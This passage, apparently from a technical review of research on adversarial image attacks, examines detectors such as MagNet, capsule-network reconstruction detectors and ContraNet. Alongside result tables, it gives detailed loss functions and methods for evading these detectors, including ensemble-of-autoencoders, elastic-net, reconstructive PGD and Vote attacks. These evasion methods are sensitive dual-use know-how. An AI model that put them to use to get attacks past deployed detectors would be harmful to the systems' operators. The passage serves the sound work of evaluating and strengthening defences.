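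The four stronger attacks are better evidence, and MagNet did well against them on MNIST. Its worst result there was against the L0 attack, which makes large changes to a few pixels. In every pair on CIFAR-10, MagNet defended better against the attack with the larger budget, which is consistent with a detector that responds to the size of the perturbation.

The combined count also doesn't show how many images the detectors caught. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, later scored MagNet purely as a detector. The table gives its detection rate at 5% FPR, with the AUC in brackets. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, and JSMA is an attack that changes the most influential pixels one after another.

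| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.2% (0.89) | 5.0% (0.52) | 76.5% (0.97) |
| PGD | 8.5% (0.66) | 4.6% (0.50) | 58.4% (0.92) |
| JSMA | 24.1% (0.83) | 5.2% (0.51) | 70.8% (0.95) |
| DeepFool | 5.7% (0.62) | 6.4% (0.54) | 43.0% (0.88) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 5.5% (0.61) | 6.3% (0.54) | 19.9% (0.81) |

A detector that flags images at random detects 5% of adversarial images at this threshold, so MagNet barely beat chance on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and SVHN, it did worst against DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which look for small perturbations instead of using all of the distortion they are allowed. These results need not contradict the original ones, because the reformer may have repaired most of the images that the detectors missed. But they mean that a 99.5% defense rate is not evidence of a detection rate near 99.5%.

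### Testing by what the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner's survey of ten detectors does not cover MagNet, which appeared in the same month, May 2017. The survey uses the three levels of attacker knowledge described earlier as a sequence of tests.

The tester begins with a strong attack that is not designed to evade the detector. A detector that fails this test will also fail against better-informed attackers. Six of the ten detectors did much worse at this stage than their designers had believed. One detected 99% of images from FGSM and JSMA, but only 81% from the Carlini–Wagner attack, even with a false positive rate of 28%.

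If the detector withstands the detector-unaware attack, the tester tries a detector-aware attack with full knowledge of the detector's parameters. If that attack succeeds, the tester checks whether it still works without those parameters by training a substitute detector on separate data, attacking the substitute, and trying the resulting images on the real detector. This last test is informative only if the first attack failed and the second succeeded.

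By this standard, Meng and Chen had tested the complete MagNet only at the first stage. Their attacks that took the defence into account targeted only the reformer.

The result of a full-knowledge test depends heavily on the attack's loss function. One of the ten detectors used dropout, which switches off random neurons, and flagged an image if the classifier's outputs varied too much from run to run. Carlini and Wagner first combined the classifier's logits and this variation into a single loss function, an approach that had worked against other detectors, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. The variation was computed from softmax probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude, so no fixed weight balanced it against the other terms.

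They then dropped the detector's score from the loss. Instead, they fixed many copies of the classifier, each with different neurons switched off, and summed the margin loss over all the copies. When every copy gives an image the same wrong label, their outputs will vary little. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Carlini and Wagner also warn against testing only on MNIST. One detector worked there because the border pixels of digit images are almost always exactly zero, and attacks tended to change them. CIFAR-10 images lack this pattern, and the detector failed on them. An autoencoder trained on digits could easily learn the same pattern, which may be part of why MagNet did better on MNIST.

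### An attack loss that includes the whole defence

In November 2017, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked MagNet under its own graybox assumptions. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the 16 available to the defender, and searched for images that worked against all 32. The loss is the three-part objective given earlier, with the classification term ℓ_c and the detector term ℓ_d each summed over the local copies:

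ℓ_c(x′) = Σⱼ max( max Zᵢ(Rⱼ(x′)) − Zₜ(Rⱼ(x′)) , −κ ), where the inner maximum runs over classes i ≠ t

ℓ_d(x′) = Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

Rⱼ is a local reformer, Dⱼ is the score of a local detector, τⱼ is that detector's threshold, and t is the target class. The classification term applies the margin loss to each reformed image, because that is the classifier's input. As with dropout, the attack sums over many copies because an image that works against all of them is likely to work against one the attacker has never seen.

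Two settings gave the attack a safety margin. It used κ = 1, so the target class had to score clearly higher than any other class on every local copy. It also used lower detection thresholds on the local copies, rejecting 1% of clean images, while MagNet's rejected 0.1%. An image that passed the local thresholds could therefore score somewhat higher on the defender's detectors and still get through. The attack ran for 10,000 steps.

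| | Success | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no defence | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST, MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

The distances are averages over 1,000 test images, each with a randomly chosen target class. With MagNet in place, the attacker needed perturbations 37% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 perturbations were still tiny, since an L2 distance of 0.45 is a typical change of about 2 steps out of 255 per colour value. On MNIST, an L2 distance of 2.25 is a typical change of about 20 steps per pixel, which a person could notice.

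This result is strong evidence against the claim that a random choice of autoencoder protects MagNet. The attacks were targeted, which is harder than the untargeted attacks in the original tests, and Carlini and Wagner did not tune the attack settings. They trained their MNIST models with the published code, but it did not include the CIFAR-10 defence, so they rebuilt that from the description. They give a single success rate for the whole system, so the results do not show whether the detectors or the reformer were harder to fool.

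In the same paper, they broke APE-GAN, a defence that reconstructs images with a generative network instead of an autoencoder. Its reconstructions of attacked images were about 35% farther from the originals than the attacked images were. A reconstruction model can make a perturbation larger because it is itself a neural network that an attacker can fool.

### Adding an L1 penalty

The Carlini–Wagner attack penalises the squared L2 distance between the original and attacked images. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added an L1 penalty to create the elastic-net attack:

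minimise c · f(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖² + β ‖x′ − x‖₁

where f is the same margin loss and β sets the weight of the new penalty. With β = 0, this is the Carlini–Wagner loss.

Changing a pixel by 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the squared distance, so the Carlini–Wagner attack can make small changes to many pixels while barely increasing its penalty. The L1 penalty grows in proportion to the size of the change, however small, which favors leaving unimportant pixels unchanged.

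To minimise this loss, Chen and colleagues follow each gradient step with a shrinkage step. The shrinkage step resets a pixel to its original value if the gradient step left it within β of that value, and otherwise moves it back toward that value by β. With β = 0.1 and an original value of 0.5, a pixel at 0.56 returns to 0.5, and one at 0.8 moves to 0.7. The resulting perturbation has fewer but larger changes.

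On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered the average L1 distance from 22.6 to 13.6 but raised the average L2 distance from 1.95 to 2.40. The largest change to any pixel rose on average from 0.51 to 0.85. With β = 0, the distances were almost the same as for the standard Carlini–Wagner attack, so the new optimiser alone made little difference.

However, the L1 penalty needed the shrinkage step to work. Carlini and Wagner keep pixels in range by writing each one as (1 + tanh w)/2 and optimising w. When Chen and colleagues added the L1 penalty to that method, the L1 distance fell only from 22.5 at β = 0 to 22.3 at β = 0.01. A tester who added the penalty without the shrinkage step would have wrongly concluded that it had no effect.

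Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, ran a detector-unaware elastic-net attack against an undefended classifier and then gave the resulting images to MagNet. They used 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset and tried κ from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10. The success rate is the share of images that pass every detector and still get a wrong label after reforming. The table shows the best result over κ for each β.

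| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST L1 | MNIST L2 | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 L1 | CIFAR-10 L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 10% | 3.55 | 1.48 | 52% | 3.68 | 0.13 |
| Elastic-net, β = 0.001 | 46.2% | 3.12 | 2.17 | 69.2% | 3.02 | 0.24 |
| Elastic-net, β = 0.01 | 87.8% | 0.53 | 2.51 | 74.5% | 2.73 | 0.38 |
| Elastic-net, β = 0.05 | 90.1% | 0.27 | 2.73 | 77.0% | 2.81 | 0.54 |
| Elastic-net, β = 0.1 | 90.2% | 0.43 | 2.80 | 78.6% | 3.23 | 0.68 |

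In these runs, the attack kept the successful image with the lowest combined L1 and L2 penalty. When it instead kept the one with the lowest L1 distance, the best result on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher, at 79.8%.

Every row used the same margin loss as the classification term, so the difference comes from the distance penalty and its effects on the perturbation. Evaluations from 2022 onwards varied the classification term instead, and measured MagNet's AUC under four classification losses.

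### The confidence dip

The results also depend heavily on κ. In *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information for Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces*, Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018) give the percentage of images that MagNet defended at each value of κ, for the Carlini–Wagner attack and for the elastic-net attack with β = 0.1. Several of them also worked on the study by Lu and colleagues.

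| κ | MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | MNIST, elastic-net | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10, elastic-net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 78.1% | 80.1% | 70.7% |
| 10 | 91.5% | 11.7% | 50.3% | 26.4% |
| 20 | 91.4% | 12.1% | 48.0% | 26.8% |
| 30 | 96.2% | 22.5% | 62.9% | 38.4% |
| 40 | 98.5% | 33.1% | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| 60 | – | – | 89.6% | 71.7% |
| 80 | – | – | 97.3% | 90.4% |

MagNet does best at low and high κ and worst in between. At κ = 0, the attack stops just past the decision boundary, and the reformer's small changes are often enough to restore the right label. At high κ, the perturbation is large enough for the detectors to catch. At medium κ, the perturbation is too large for the reformer to undo but too small for the detectors to catch. Meng and Chen had seen the same dip on CIFAR-10 and called it a window of opportunity for the attacker, but in their tests MagNet still defended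 more than 80% of images at every κ.

A test at a single value of κ can therefore be very misleading. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, MagNet defends 80% of images at κ = 0 and 97% at κ = 80, but only 48% at κ = 20. Adding the L1 penalty at κ = 20 lowers this rate by another 21 percentage points, less than the 32-point drop from raising κ from 0 to 20.

### Retrained versions of MagNet

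Lu and colleagues also tried to strengthen MagNet, partly on Meng's advice. On MNIST they tested one version with the two divergence detectors that Meng and Chen had used only on CIFAR-10, one with 256 filters in each hidden layer instead of 3, and one with both changes.

| MNIST | Default | Divergence detectors added | 256 filters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 99.1% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
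| Elastic-net success, β = 0.001 | 46.2% | 7.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Elastic-net success, β = 0.1 | 90.2% | 55.6% | 94.3% | 65.1% |

The divergence detectors helped at both values of β, although the attack with β = 0.1 still succeeded more than half the time. They may have helped partly by rejecting more images of every kind, since accuracy on clean images fell by 1.4 points.

Autoencoders with more filters defended better against the attack with β = 0.001 and slightly worse against the one with β = 0.1. The pattern was clearer on CIFAR-10, where the larger autoencoders cut attack success from 69.2% to 55.6% at β = 0.001 but raised it from 78.6% to 91.5% at β = 0.1. Testing only at β = 0.001 would have made the larger autoencoders look like an improvement. One possible explanation, which Lu and colleagues did not test, is that a more capable autoencoder also copies large isolated changes more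 faithfully, which would keep the reconstruction error low and leave the perturbation in the reformed image.

Changing the autoencoders' training loss from squared to absolute error did not help against the elastic-net attack either. Hsu and colleagues added a detector that estimates the mutual information between the classifier's outputs on the original image and on its reconstruction. At κ = 15 on MNIST, it raised the share of elastic-net images defended from 9.7% to 41.8%. On CIFAR-10, it added at most 3.8 percentage points against any attack.

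### How much of the effect comes from the L1 penalty

The attacks are hard to compare because the elastic-net perturbations were larger in L2. On CIFAR-10, their average L2 distance at β = 0.1 was more than five times that of the Carlini–Wagner attack. The fairest comparison in the table is at β = 0.001, where success rose from 52% to 69% with a slightly smaller L1 distance, but the L2 distance also roughly doubled, so even this pair does not isolate the effect of the penalty. The averages also cover only successful attacks, so the Carlini–Wagner figure on MNIST comes from the 10% of images on which that attack worked, and these may have been the easiest to attack.

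There is some evidence that perturbation size does not fully explain why some attacks succeed against MagNet more often than others. Lu and colleagues note that raising κ makes the perturbation larger, yet the Carlini–Wagner attack never exceeded a 10% success rate on MNIST at any κ they tried. Beyond κ = 15, larger perturbations made the attack easier to stop. For the elastic-net attacks on MNIST, raising β from 0.001 to 0.01 nearly doubled the success rate but increased the L2 distance by only 16%. In Meng and Chen's own results on MNIST, MagNet performed worst against the L0 attack, which also concentrates its changes on a few pixels. Concentrated perturbations seem likely to be harder for MagNet to defend against on MNIST, but the evidence is weaker on CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues list distances only at the most successful κ, so their results do not allow a comparison at equal L2 distance.

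It is also unclear why concentrated changes would escape the detectors. A detector using the L1 norm adds up errors across the whole image, so it should respond less to a few large changes than to many small ones. That does not explain why the other MNIST detector, which uses the L2 norm, also missed the concentrated changes.

The L1 distances printed for MNIST cannot be right. The L1 norm of any perturbation is at least as large as its L2 norm, and the same holds for averages over the same images. Yet in seven of the eight elastic-net results on MNIST, the L1 average is smaller than the L2 average, as in 0.43 against 2.80. Chen and colleagues found L1 distances of about 12 to 23 for MNIST perturbations with L2 distances of about 2 to 2.9. The L2 figures from Lu and colleagues look plausible by comparison, as do their L1 figures for CIFAR-10. The error does not affect the success rates, but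 the MNIST table is not evidence that the attack achieved small L1 distances.

Lu and colleagues could not reproduce MagNet's original results, even though Meng helped them understand the training procedure. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was 86.9% accurate on clean images, compared with 90.6% for the original. At the worst κ on CIFAR-10, their MagNet defended only 48% of Carlini–Wagner images, compared with more than 80% for the original. That gap is larger than the one between the Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net attacks on their own version. On MNIST the gap was smaller, with 90% defended at the worst κ, compared with more than 99% in the original. The success rates of 80% and 90% were therefore measured on a weaker MagNet than the one Meng and Chen tested. The ranking of the two attacks is more reliable than the rates, because both attacks faced the same retrained models, and the ranking held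 for every retrained version they tried.

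## 2018 to 2022: Reconstruction from the predicted class, and attacks that lower the error

MagNet's autoencoders rebuild an image without using the classifier's label, so they may miss an attacked image that still looks natural. From 2018, researchers tried rebuilding the image from the predicted class, so that a wrong label should give a poor reconstruction. This worked well against some ordinary attacks on handwritten digits, but much less well when the attack loss included the reconstruction error, and it mostly failed on colour images.

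### How the label enters the reconstruction

DARCCC, the detector by Frosst and colleagues, uses a network with one capsule, or group of neurons, for each class. Each capsule outputs a vector whose length represents the network's confidence that the class is present, and the network predicts the class with the longest vector.

A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from that vector alone. During training, the decoder always receives the vector for the correct class, so it never learns to draw a 4 from the vector for a 9.

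Qin and colleagues, a group that included all three creators of DARCCC, tested whether the idea depends on capsules. They compared three models with the same number of parameters:

- a capsule network, which rebuilds the image from the predicted class's capsule;
- a masked convolutional network, an ordinary image classifier whose last hidden layer they split into one group of neurons per class, with only the predicted class's group passed to the decoder;
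- an unmasked convolutional network, which passes the whole last hidden layer to the decoder and so does not use the label.

They set each threshold at the 95th percentile of reconstruction errors on clean validation images, which gives a false positive rate of 5%. They did not adjust it for any attack.

### The reconstructive attack

An attacker who knows about this detector can try to lower the reconstruction error while changing the label. Frosst and colleagues first did this by modifying the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. Qin and colleagues then built a version on PGD. Each iteration of their untargeted attack has two stages:

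1. Move every pixel by cβ in the direction that raises the cross-entropy for the true class, then clip the perturbation to the budget.
2. Rebuild the image from whichever class the network now predicts, move every pixel by c(1 − β) in the direction that lowers the reconstruction error, and clip again.

In symbols, the two updates are

δ ← clip( δ + cβ · sign(∇CE(x + δ, y)) )

δ ← clip( δ − c(1 − β) · sign(∇‖r(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖₂) )

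Here c is the step size and r is the reconstruction from the predicted class. Setting β to 1 gives ordinary PGD, and setting it to 0 gives an attack that only lowers the reconstruction error. The targeted attack raises the probability of the target class in the first stage and lowers the error of that class's reconstruction in the second. Qin and colleagues tuned β for each model and dataset to get as many images as possible past the whole system.

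For targeted attacks, they also tried minimising a single weighted sum, β times the cross-entropy for the target plus (1 − β) times the reconstruction error. The two-stage attack was stronger, though they do not explain why. A likely reason is that PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient. If, at some pixel, the reconstruction error's gradient is 50 times as large as the cross-entropy's and points the other way, the single sum moves that pixel to lower the reconstruction error unless β is above 0.98. The two-stage attack takes the sign of each gradient separately, so their sizes do not matter. With c = 0.01 and β = 0.6, the cross-entropy step moves the pixel by 0.006 and the reconstruction step moves it back by 0.004.

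The advantage may be small. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison against a later capsule detector on CIFAR-10 and found the two-stage attack only slightly better.

### Results with and without the reconstruction term

The table gives Qin and colleagues' results for targeted attacks. Each cell shows the percentage of attacks that produced the target label, then the percentage that both produced it and passed the detector (the undetected rate). Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. PGD and the reconstructive attack had an L∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The Carlini–Wagner attack instead searched for a small L2 perturbation and did not take the detector into account.

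| Dataset and model | Ordinary PGD | Reconstructive PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, capsule | 86 / 0 | 50.7 / 33.7 | 99 / 2 |
| MNIST, masked convolutional | 95 / 0 | 98.6 / 68.1 | 89 / 8 |
| MNIST, unmasked convolutional | 100 / 0 | 95.5 / 71.2 | 100 / 47 |
| Fashion-MNIST, capsule | 55 / 10 | 53.7 / 29.8 | 100 / 26 |
| Fashion-MNIST, masked convolutional | 89 / 28 | 78.1 / 72.0 | 87 / 37 |
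| Fashion-MNIST, unmasked convolutional | 98 / 19 | 94.6 / 88.4 | 99 / 81 |
| SVHN, capsule | 84 / 46 | 82.0 / 79.2 | 100 / 90 |
| SVHN, masked convolutional | 99 / 90 | 99.0 / 97.9 | 99 / 93 |
| SVHN, unmasked convolutional | 100 / 86 | 99.5 / 99.3 | 100 / 94 |

(For the reconstructive attack on the masked network on Fashion-MNIST, the paper also prints 89.8 / 84.4. That pair matches its result for a different, untargeted attack, so it is probably a copying error.)

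On MNIST, adding the reconstruction term raised the capsule model's undetected rate from 0% to 33.7%, even though the attack fooled the classifier less often. The detector caught all the successful ordinary attacks but only about a third of the successful reconstructive ones.

The 0% for ordinary PGD is probably due partly to the large budget. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 8.4, several times what the Carlini–Wagner attack typically needs on MNIST. A decoder that works from one short vector cannot reproduce such noise, so the reconstruction error rises. The Carlini–Wagner attack got 2% of its targeted images and 19% of its untargeted images past the capsule model.

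On SVHN, the detector caught about 3% of the successful reconstructive attacks on the capsule model, fewer than the 5% that random flagging would catch at the same false positive rate. The Carlini–Wagner attack still had a higher undetected rate, 90% compared with 79.2%, because it fooled the classifier every time. Testing only the detector-aware reconstructive attack would therefore have understated the worst case.

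Qin and colleagues conclude that the reconstructive attack can evade detection but fools the classifier much less often than a standard attack. This is true of the capsule model on MNIST, but switching from the standard attack to the reconstructive one lowered the success rate only from 84% to 82% on SVHN, and raised it for the masked network on MNIST.

They also conclude that capsule networks are better than convolutional ones at detecting attacks. The capsule model has the lowest undetected rate in every row for the reconstructive attack, but on MNIST most of that advantage came from the classifier, not the detector. Among attacks that fooled the classifier, 66% passed the detector on the capsule model and 69% on the masked network. The capsule detector had a much larger advantage on Fashion-MNIST, where the figures were 55% and 92%.

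### Do the undetected images resemble the target class?

Frosst and colleagues noticed that many images that fooled the capsule network no longer looked like the originals. When they altered images of house numbers to be classified as 0, the results often did look like a 0. Qin and colleagues saw the same thing and argued that a detector may be right to pass such an image, since a person might also give it the target label. If so, the undetected rate overstates how often the detector fails.

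They offer two pieces of evidence. On Fashion-MNIST, attacks on the capsule network succeeded much more often between classes that look alike, while class similarity mattered far less for the convolutional networks. They also showed randomly chosen undetected adversarial images from SVHN, and many of those made against the capsule network resembled a 0.

The large perturbation budgets weaken this evidence. In DARCCC's ordinary BIM tests, the perturbation limit grew by 0.01 with every step. If the reconstructive attack followed the same rule, its 100 steps would have let any pixel change from black to white. Qin and colleagues used a budget of about 25/255 on SVHN, about three times the common 8/255. A large enough budget lets an attack redraw a digit, so the original label may no longer be correct. That would be a flaw in the test, but it would not show that the detector is secure at smaller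 budgets.

They also did not count how many undetected images had changed their apparent class, so their rates cannot be corrected for it. Even if half of the undetected SVHN images looked like the target class, the capsule model's undetected rate would still be about 40%.

A fair test needs people who do not know the attack's target label. In their follow-up, Qin and colleagues asked participants to label attacked images. Participants often chose the target label for undetected attacks on the new capsule model, but not for those on the baseline models. This supports the claim for the new model, but not for the earlier SVHN results, which came from a different model and a larger budget.

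The follow-up model flags an image if it fails any of three checks:

- its distance from the winning capsule's reconstruction exceeds a threshold;
- some other class's capsule gives a closer reconstruction;
- the classifier gives the winning reconstruction a different label from the input.

To make the third check more reliable, they trained the network so that its reconstructions keep the predicted label. The detector-aware attack again has two stages, and its second stage minimises

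α₁ ‖r_t − x′‖ − α₂ · mean‖r_k − x′‖ + α₃ · CE(r_t, t)

where r_t is the reconstruction from the target class, the mean covers the reconstructions r_k from all other classes, and the weights α balance the three checks. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, fewer than half of these attacks produced the target label.

The middle term of the attack loss does not match the check it is meant to defeat. The detector compares the winning reconstruction with the closest rival, but the term averages over all rivals, so the attack can improve its loss by pushing away reconstructions that were already distant. Using only the closest rival would probably make a stronger test, for the same reason that the margin loss considers only the nearest wrong class.

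### The Vote Attack

Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, suspected that capsule networks had resisted attack partly because their gradients were hard to use. Before the final layer, many smaller capsules produce votes, which are vectors predicting what each class's capsule should output. A procedure called routing then repeatedly adjusts the votes' weights, favoring votes that agree with the emerging result. An ordinary attack has to follow the gradient back through all of these adjustments.

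The Vote Attack skips routing and averages the votes with equal weight. It then scales the averaged vectors to lengths between 0 and 1 with the network's usual function and computes cross-entropy from those lengths. The loss therefore comes from a simplified network, but the attack counts as successful only if the image fools the original network, which includes routing.

Gu and colleagues first tested the Vote Attack without a detector, using PGD against a capsule network on CIFAR-10. The Vote Attack reduced the network's accuracy to 4.8%, compared with 17.3% for an attack on the final capsules. Scaling each vote before averaging made little difference (4.1%), but computing a separate loss for each vote and averaging the losses left accuracy at 43.3%, because a few votes with very large losses dominated the gradient. A tester who tried only this last version would have concluded that attacking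 votes does not work.

They then attacked Qin and colleagues' detector, set to the same 5% false positive rate. The table shows the success rate and undetected rate of their untargeted PGD attacks on the capsule model.

| Dataset | Final capsules, detector ignored | Votes, detector ignored | Final capsules, with reconstruction stage | Votes, with reconstruction stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 77.9 / 33.1 | 93.4 / 34.1 | 77.2 / 57.8 | 93.4 / 67.1 |
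| Fashion-MNIST | 90.6 / 51.4 | 94.7 / 55.3 | 89.7 / 78.2 | 95.6 / 86.1 |
| SVHN | 99.6 / 92.2 | 99.9 / 93.3 | 97.8 / 94.7 | 100 / 96.8 |

On MNIST, adding the reconstruction stage to an attack on the final capsules raised the undetected rate by about 25 points, and switching the target to votes raised it by another 9. On Fashion-MNIST, the Vote Attack also removed the capsule model's advantage. Its undetected rate against that model was 86.1%, higher than the 81.2% Gu and colleagues measured for the masked convolutional network.

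The Vote Attack fooled the capsule network more often than the attack on the final capsules, yet Gu and colleagues saw no obvious visual difference between the images from the two attacks. At least some of the earlier failures therefore came from a poor attack loss rather than a need to make the image look like the target class. Some of the undetected images still looked like that class, however.

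Qin and colleagues reported an undetected rate of 0% for ordinary untargeted PGD on MNIST, but Gu and colleagues later reported 33.1%. The attack run by Gu and colleagues fooled the classifier less often, 77.9% of the time compared with 99%, which suggests that it used smaller perturbations or fewer steps. Smaller perturbations raise the reconstruction error less. The earlier 0% therefore depended on the particular attack settings.

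### Training the autoencoder to preserve predictions

Another way to bring the classifier into the reconstruction is to change how the autoencoder learns. Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, argue that an autoencoder trained to minimise pixel error has the wrong goal. It learns to copy its input closely, and a close copy may include the perturbation. They train theirs to minimise

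KL( M(x) ‖ M(AE(x)) )

where M gives the classifier's probabilities and AE(x) is the autoencoder's output. There is no pixel term, so the output can look like noise as long as the classifier treats it like the original. The same divergence serves as the detection score. MagNet's divergence detectors made a similar comparison, but with autoencoders trained on pixel error.

The system also corrects labels. It outputs the classifier's label for the reconstruction if the score is above the threshold, and the label for the original image otherwise.

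On CIFAR-10, under a detector-unaware Carlini–Wagner attack on the stronger classifier, accuracy with the defence was 80.5% when the autoencoder was trained with the new loss and 16.5% when it was trained on pixel error. On MNIST, the two versions differed by less than half a percentage point.

Vacanti and Van Looveren tested detector-aware attacks by running them through both the autoencoder and the classifier. The table compares the AUCs, and its CIFAR-10 results are for the stronger classifier. SLIDE is an L1 attack that changes only the pixels with the largest gradients.

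| Dataset and attack | AUC, attack on the classifier alone | AUC, attack through the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 0.999 | above 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | about 0.984 | 0.854 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 0.930 | 0.767 |
| CIFAR-10, SLIDE | 0.888 | 0.727 |

The attack in the right-hand column used a loss designed to make the classifier mislabel the reconstruction, not to evade the detector, so these results don't show that the detector still works against an informed attacker. The attack succeeded almost every time, while the classifier's accuracy on the attacked CIFAR-10 images themselves stayed at 90.6% for Carlini–Wagner and 92.3% for SLIDE, compared with 93.2% on clean images.

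Achieving this goal tends to raise the detection score. Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 on the attacked image and "dog" a probability of 0.95 on its reconstruction. The divergence is then about 2.65. If the classifier gave "dog" a probability of 0.95 on both, the label would be wrong and the divergence would be zero. An attack on the detector should aim for the second case, for example by adding a margin loss on the image to one on its reconstruction, with the same wrong class as the target of both. Vacanti and Van Looveren do not report such an attack.

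The attack they ran still threatens the correction step. Most of these images already had the right label, so the system gives a wrong answer mainly when the detector flags them. If a system rejected flagged images instead of correcting them, the same attack would mostly cause false alarms. A high AUC does not mean that the defence has stopped an evasive attacker in either case.

They suggest combining versions of the autoencoder saved at different points in training, because the attacks did not transfer well between them. Switching to an earlier version raised the accuracy of the corrected labels on CIFAR-10 from almost 0% to 67.6% against the Carlini–Wagner attack and 73.9% against SLIDE. However, these attacks targeted only one version, and Carlini and Wagner had already defeated MagNet's random choice of autoencoder by attacking many copies at once.

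### ContraNet

The detectors built on DARCCC compare images by pixel distance, which is an unreliable measure of whether two colour photographs show the same thing. *MixDefense* (2021) proposed a detector called ContraNet, which uses a learned measure of similarity instead. *What You See is Not What the Network Infers* (2022) developed and tested the design in more detail.

ContraNet has an encoder that summarises low-level features of the input, such as colour and texture. A generator combines this summary with the predicted label to produce a new image. If the label is right, the new image should closely match the input. If it is wrong, the new image should take on features of the wrong class. ContraNet then applies three tests and rejects the input if it fails any of them:

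- a network trained to judge whether the input and the generated image match, called the deep metric model;
- a discriminator, which looks only at the generated image and judges whether it is realistic for the predicted label;
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), a fixed formula that compares local patterns in the two images.

ContraNet is partly supervised, because the training data for its deep metric model included adversarial examples from PGD. Its results on PGD are therefore weaker evidence of how well it detects unfamiliar attacks. But it did nearly as well on attacks missing from that training data. In detector-unaware tests on CIFAR-10, at a 5% false positive rate, it detected 92.6% of successful PGD attacks, 92.5% of Carlini–Wagner attacks and 89.1% of elastic-net attacks.

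In the same experiment, MagNet detected 76.7% of PGD examples, while Zhao and colleagues measured 4.6% on the same dataset at the same false positive rate. Comparing a new detector's result with a MagNet baseline from another paper is therefore unreliable.

*What You See is Not What the Network Infers* argues that ContraNet should also resist detector-aware attacks, because an adversarial image can pass only if it matches a generated picture of the wrong class, and such an image would no longer be deceptive. This assumes that the similarity tests respond to what a person would see. But the deep metric model is itself a neural network, so an attacker may be able to fool it without changing the image's apparent content.

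The detector-aware experiments used several losses, each adding a different combination of ContraNet's components to the classification loss. With PGD and budgets below 0.1, the most effective loss added only the deep metric model. That model did most of the detecting at those budgets, so terms for the other components mainly made the optimisation harder. At larger budgets, the discriminator and SSIM also began to detect adversarial images, and the best loss had to include them.

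The strongest test used Orthogonal PGD, which Bryniarski and colleagues designed to keep the goals of fooling the classifier and evading the detector from interfering with each other. The table shows system robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false positive rate.

| Detector term in the attack loss | ε = 0.01 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| All components | 85.4% | 63.7% |
| Deep metric model only | 79.3% | 38.1% |
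| Deep metric model only, with a classifier trained to resist attacks | 93.7% | 89.8% |

Removing terms from the loss lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 by more than 25 points, with the same attack method and budget. Including every component in the loss would have made ContraNet look far stronger, even though it seems more thorough. ContraNet's 38.1% is still much better than the results of the four other detectors, which all scored below 1% at that budget.

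It also means that about 62% of the attacks succeeded. To support its claim that successful attacks lose their deceptive character, the paper shows example images at budgets from 0.01 to 0.5, and at 0.5 a pixel can change by half its range. Researchers use 8/255 because changes of that size normally don't alter the class an image appears to show. Showing that most of the successful attacks at that budget look like another class would require people to label them, as in the study by Qin and colleagues.

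The 89.8% in the last row is probably too high. Against AutoAttack, which ignores the detector, the same combination of ContraNet and classifier had a robust accuracy of 85.0%, at what appears to be the same perturbation budget. An attacker who knows about the detector can also ignore it, so a well-optimised detector-aware attack should lower accuracy at least as much.

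## 2018 to 2021: Why attack losses fail, and how an attack balances two goals

The attack that targeted every component of ContraNet missed many adversarial examples that a simpler loss found. An attack can fail this way because its loss has no usable gradient for PGD to follow, or because the steps that lower the detector's score undo the misclassification. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers developed fixes for both problems and used them to break or badly weaken more than 20 published defences.

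### Why cross-entropy fails on a very confident classifier

Written in terms of logits, cross-entropy is

CE = −log p_y = −Z_y + log Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ)

The derivative of −Z_y is −1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to Zᵢ is exp(Zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ), which is just pᵢ. Adding the two gives

∂CE/∂Z_y = p_y − 1, and ∂CE/∂Zᵢ = pᵢ for each wrong class i

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

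∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓZ_y + Σᵢ pᵢ ∇ₓZᵢ, where the sum runs over the wrong classes

If the classifier gives the true class a probability close to 1, every coefficient in this formula is close to 0. PGD under an L∞ budget uses only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic a tiny gradient would work as well as a large one. But neural networks usually run in single precision, which rounds positive numbers far below 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack doesn't change the pixels.

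The table shows this for the cat photograph from earlier, with its logits multiplied by 10 and by 200. It also gives the DLR loss, a later alternative to cross-entropy.
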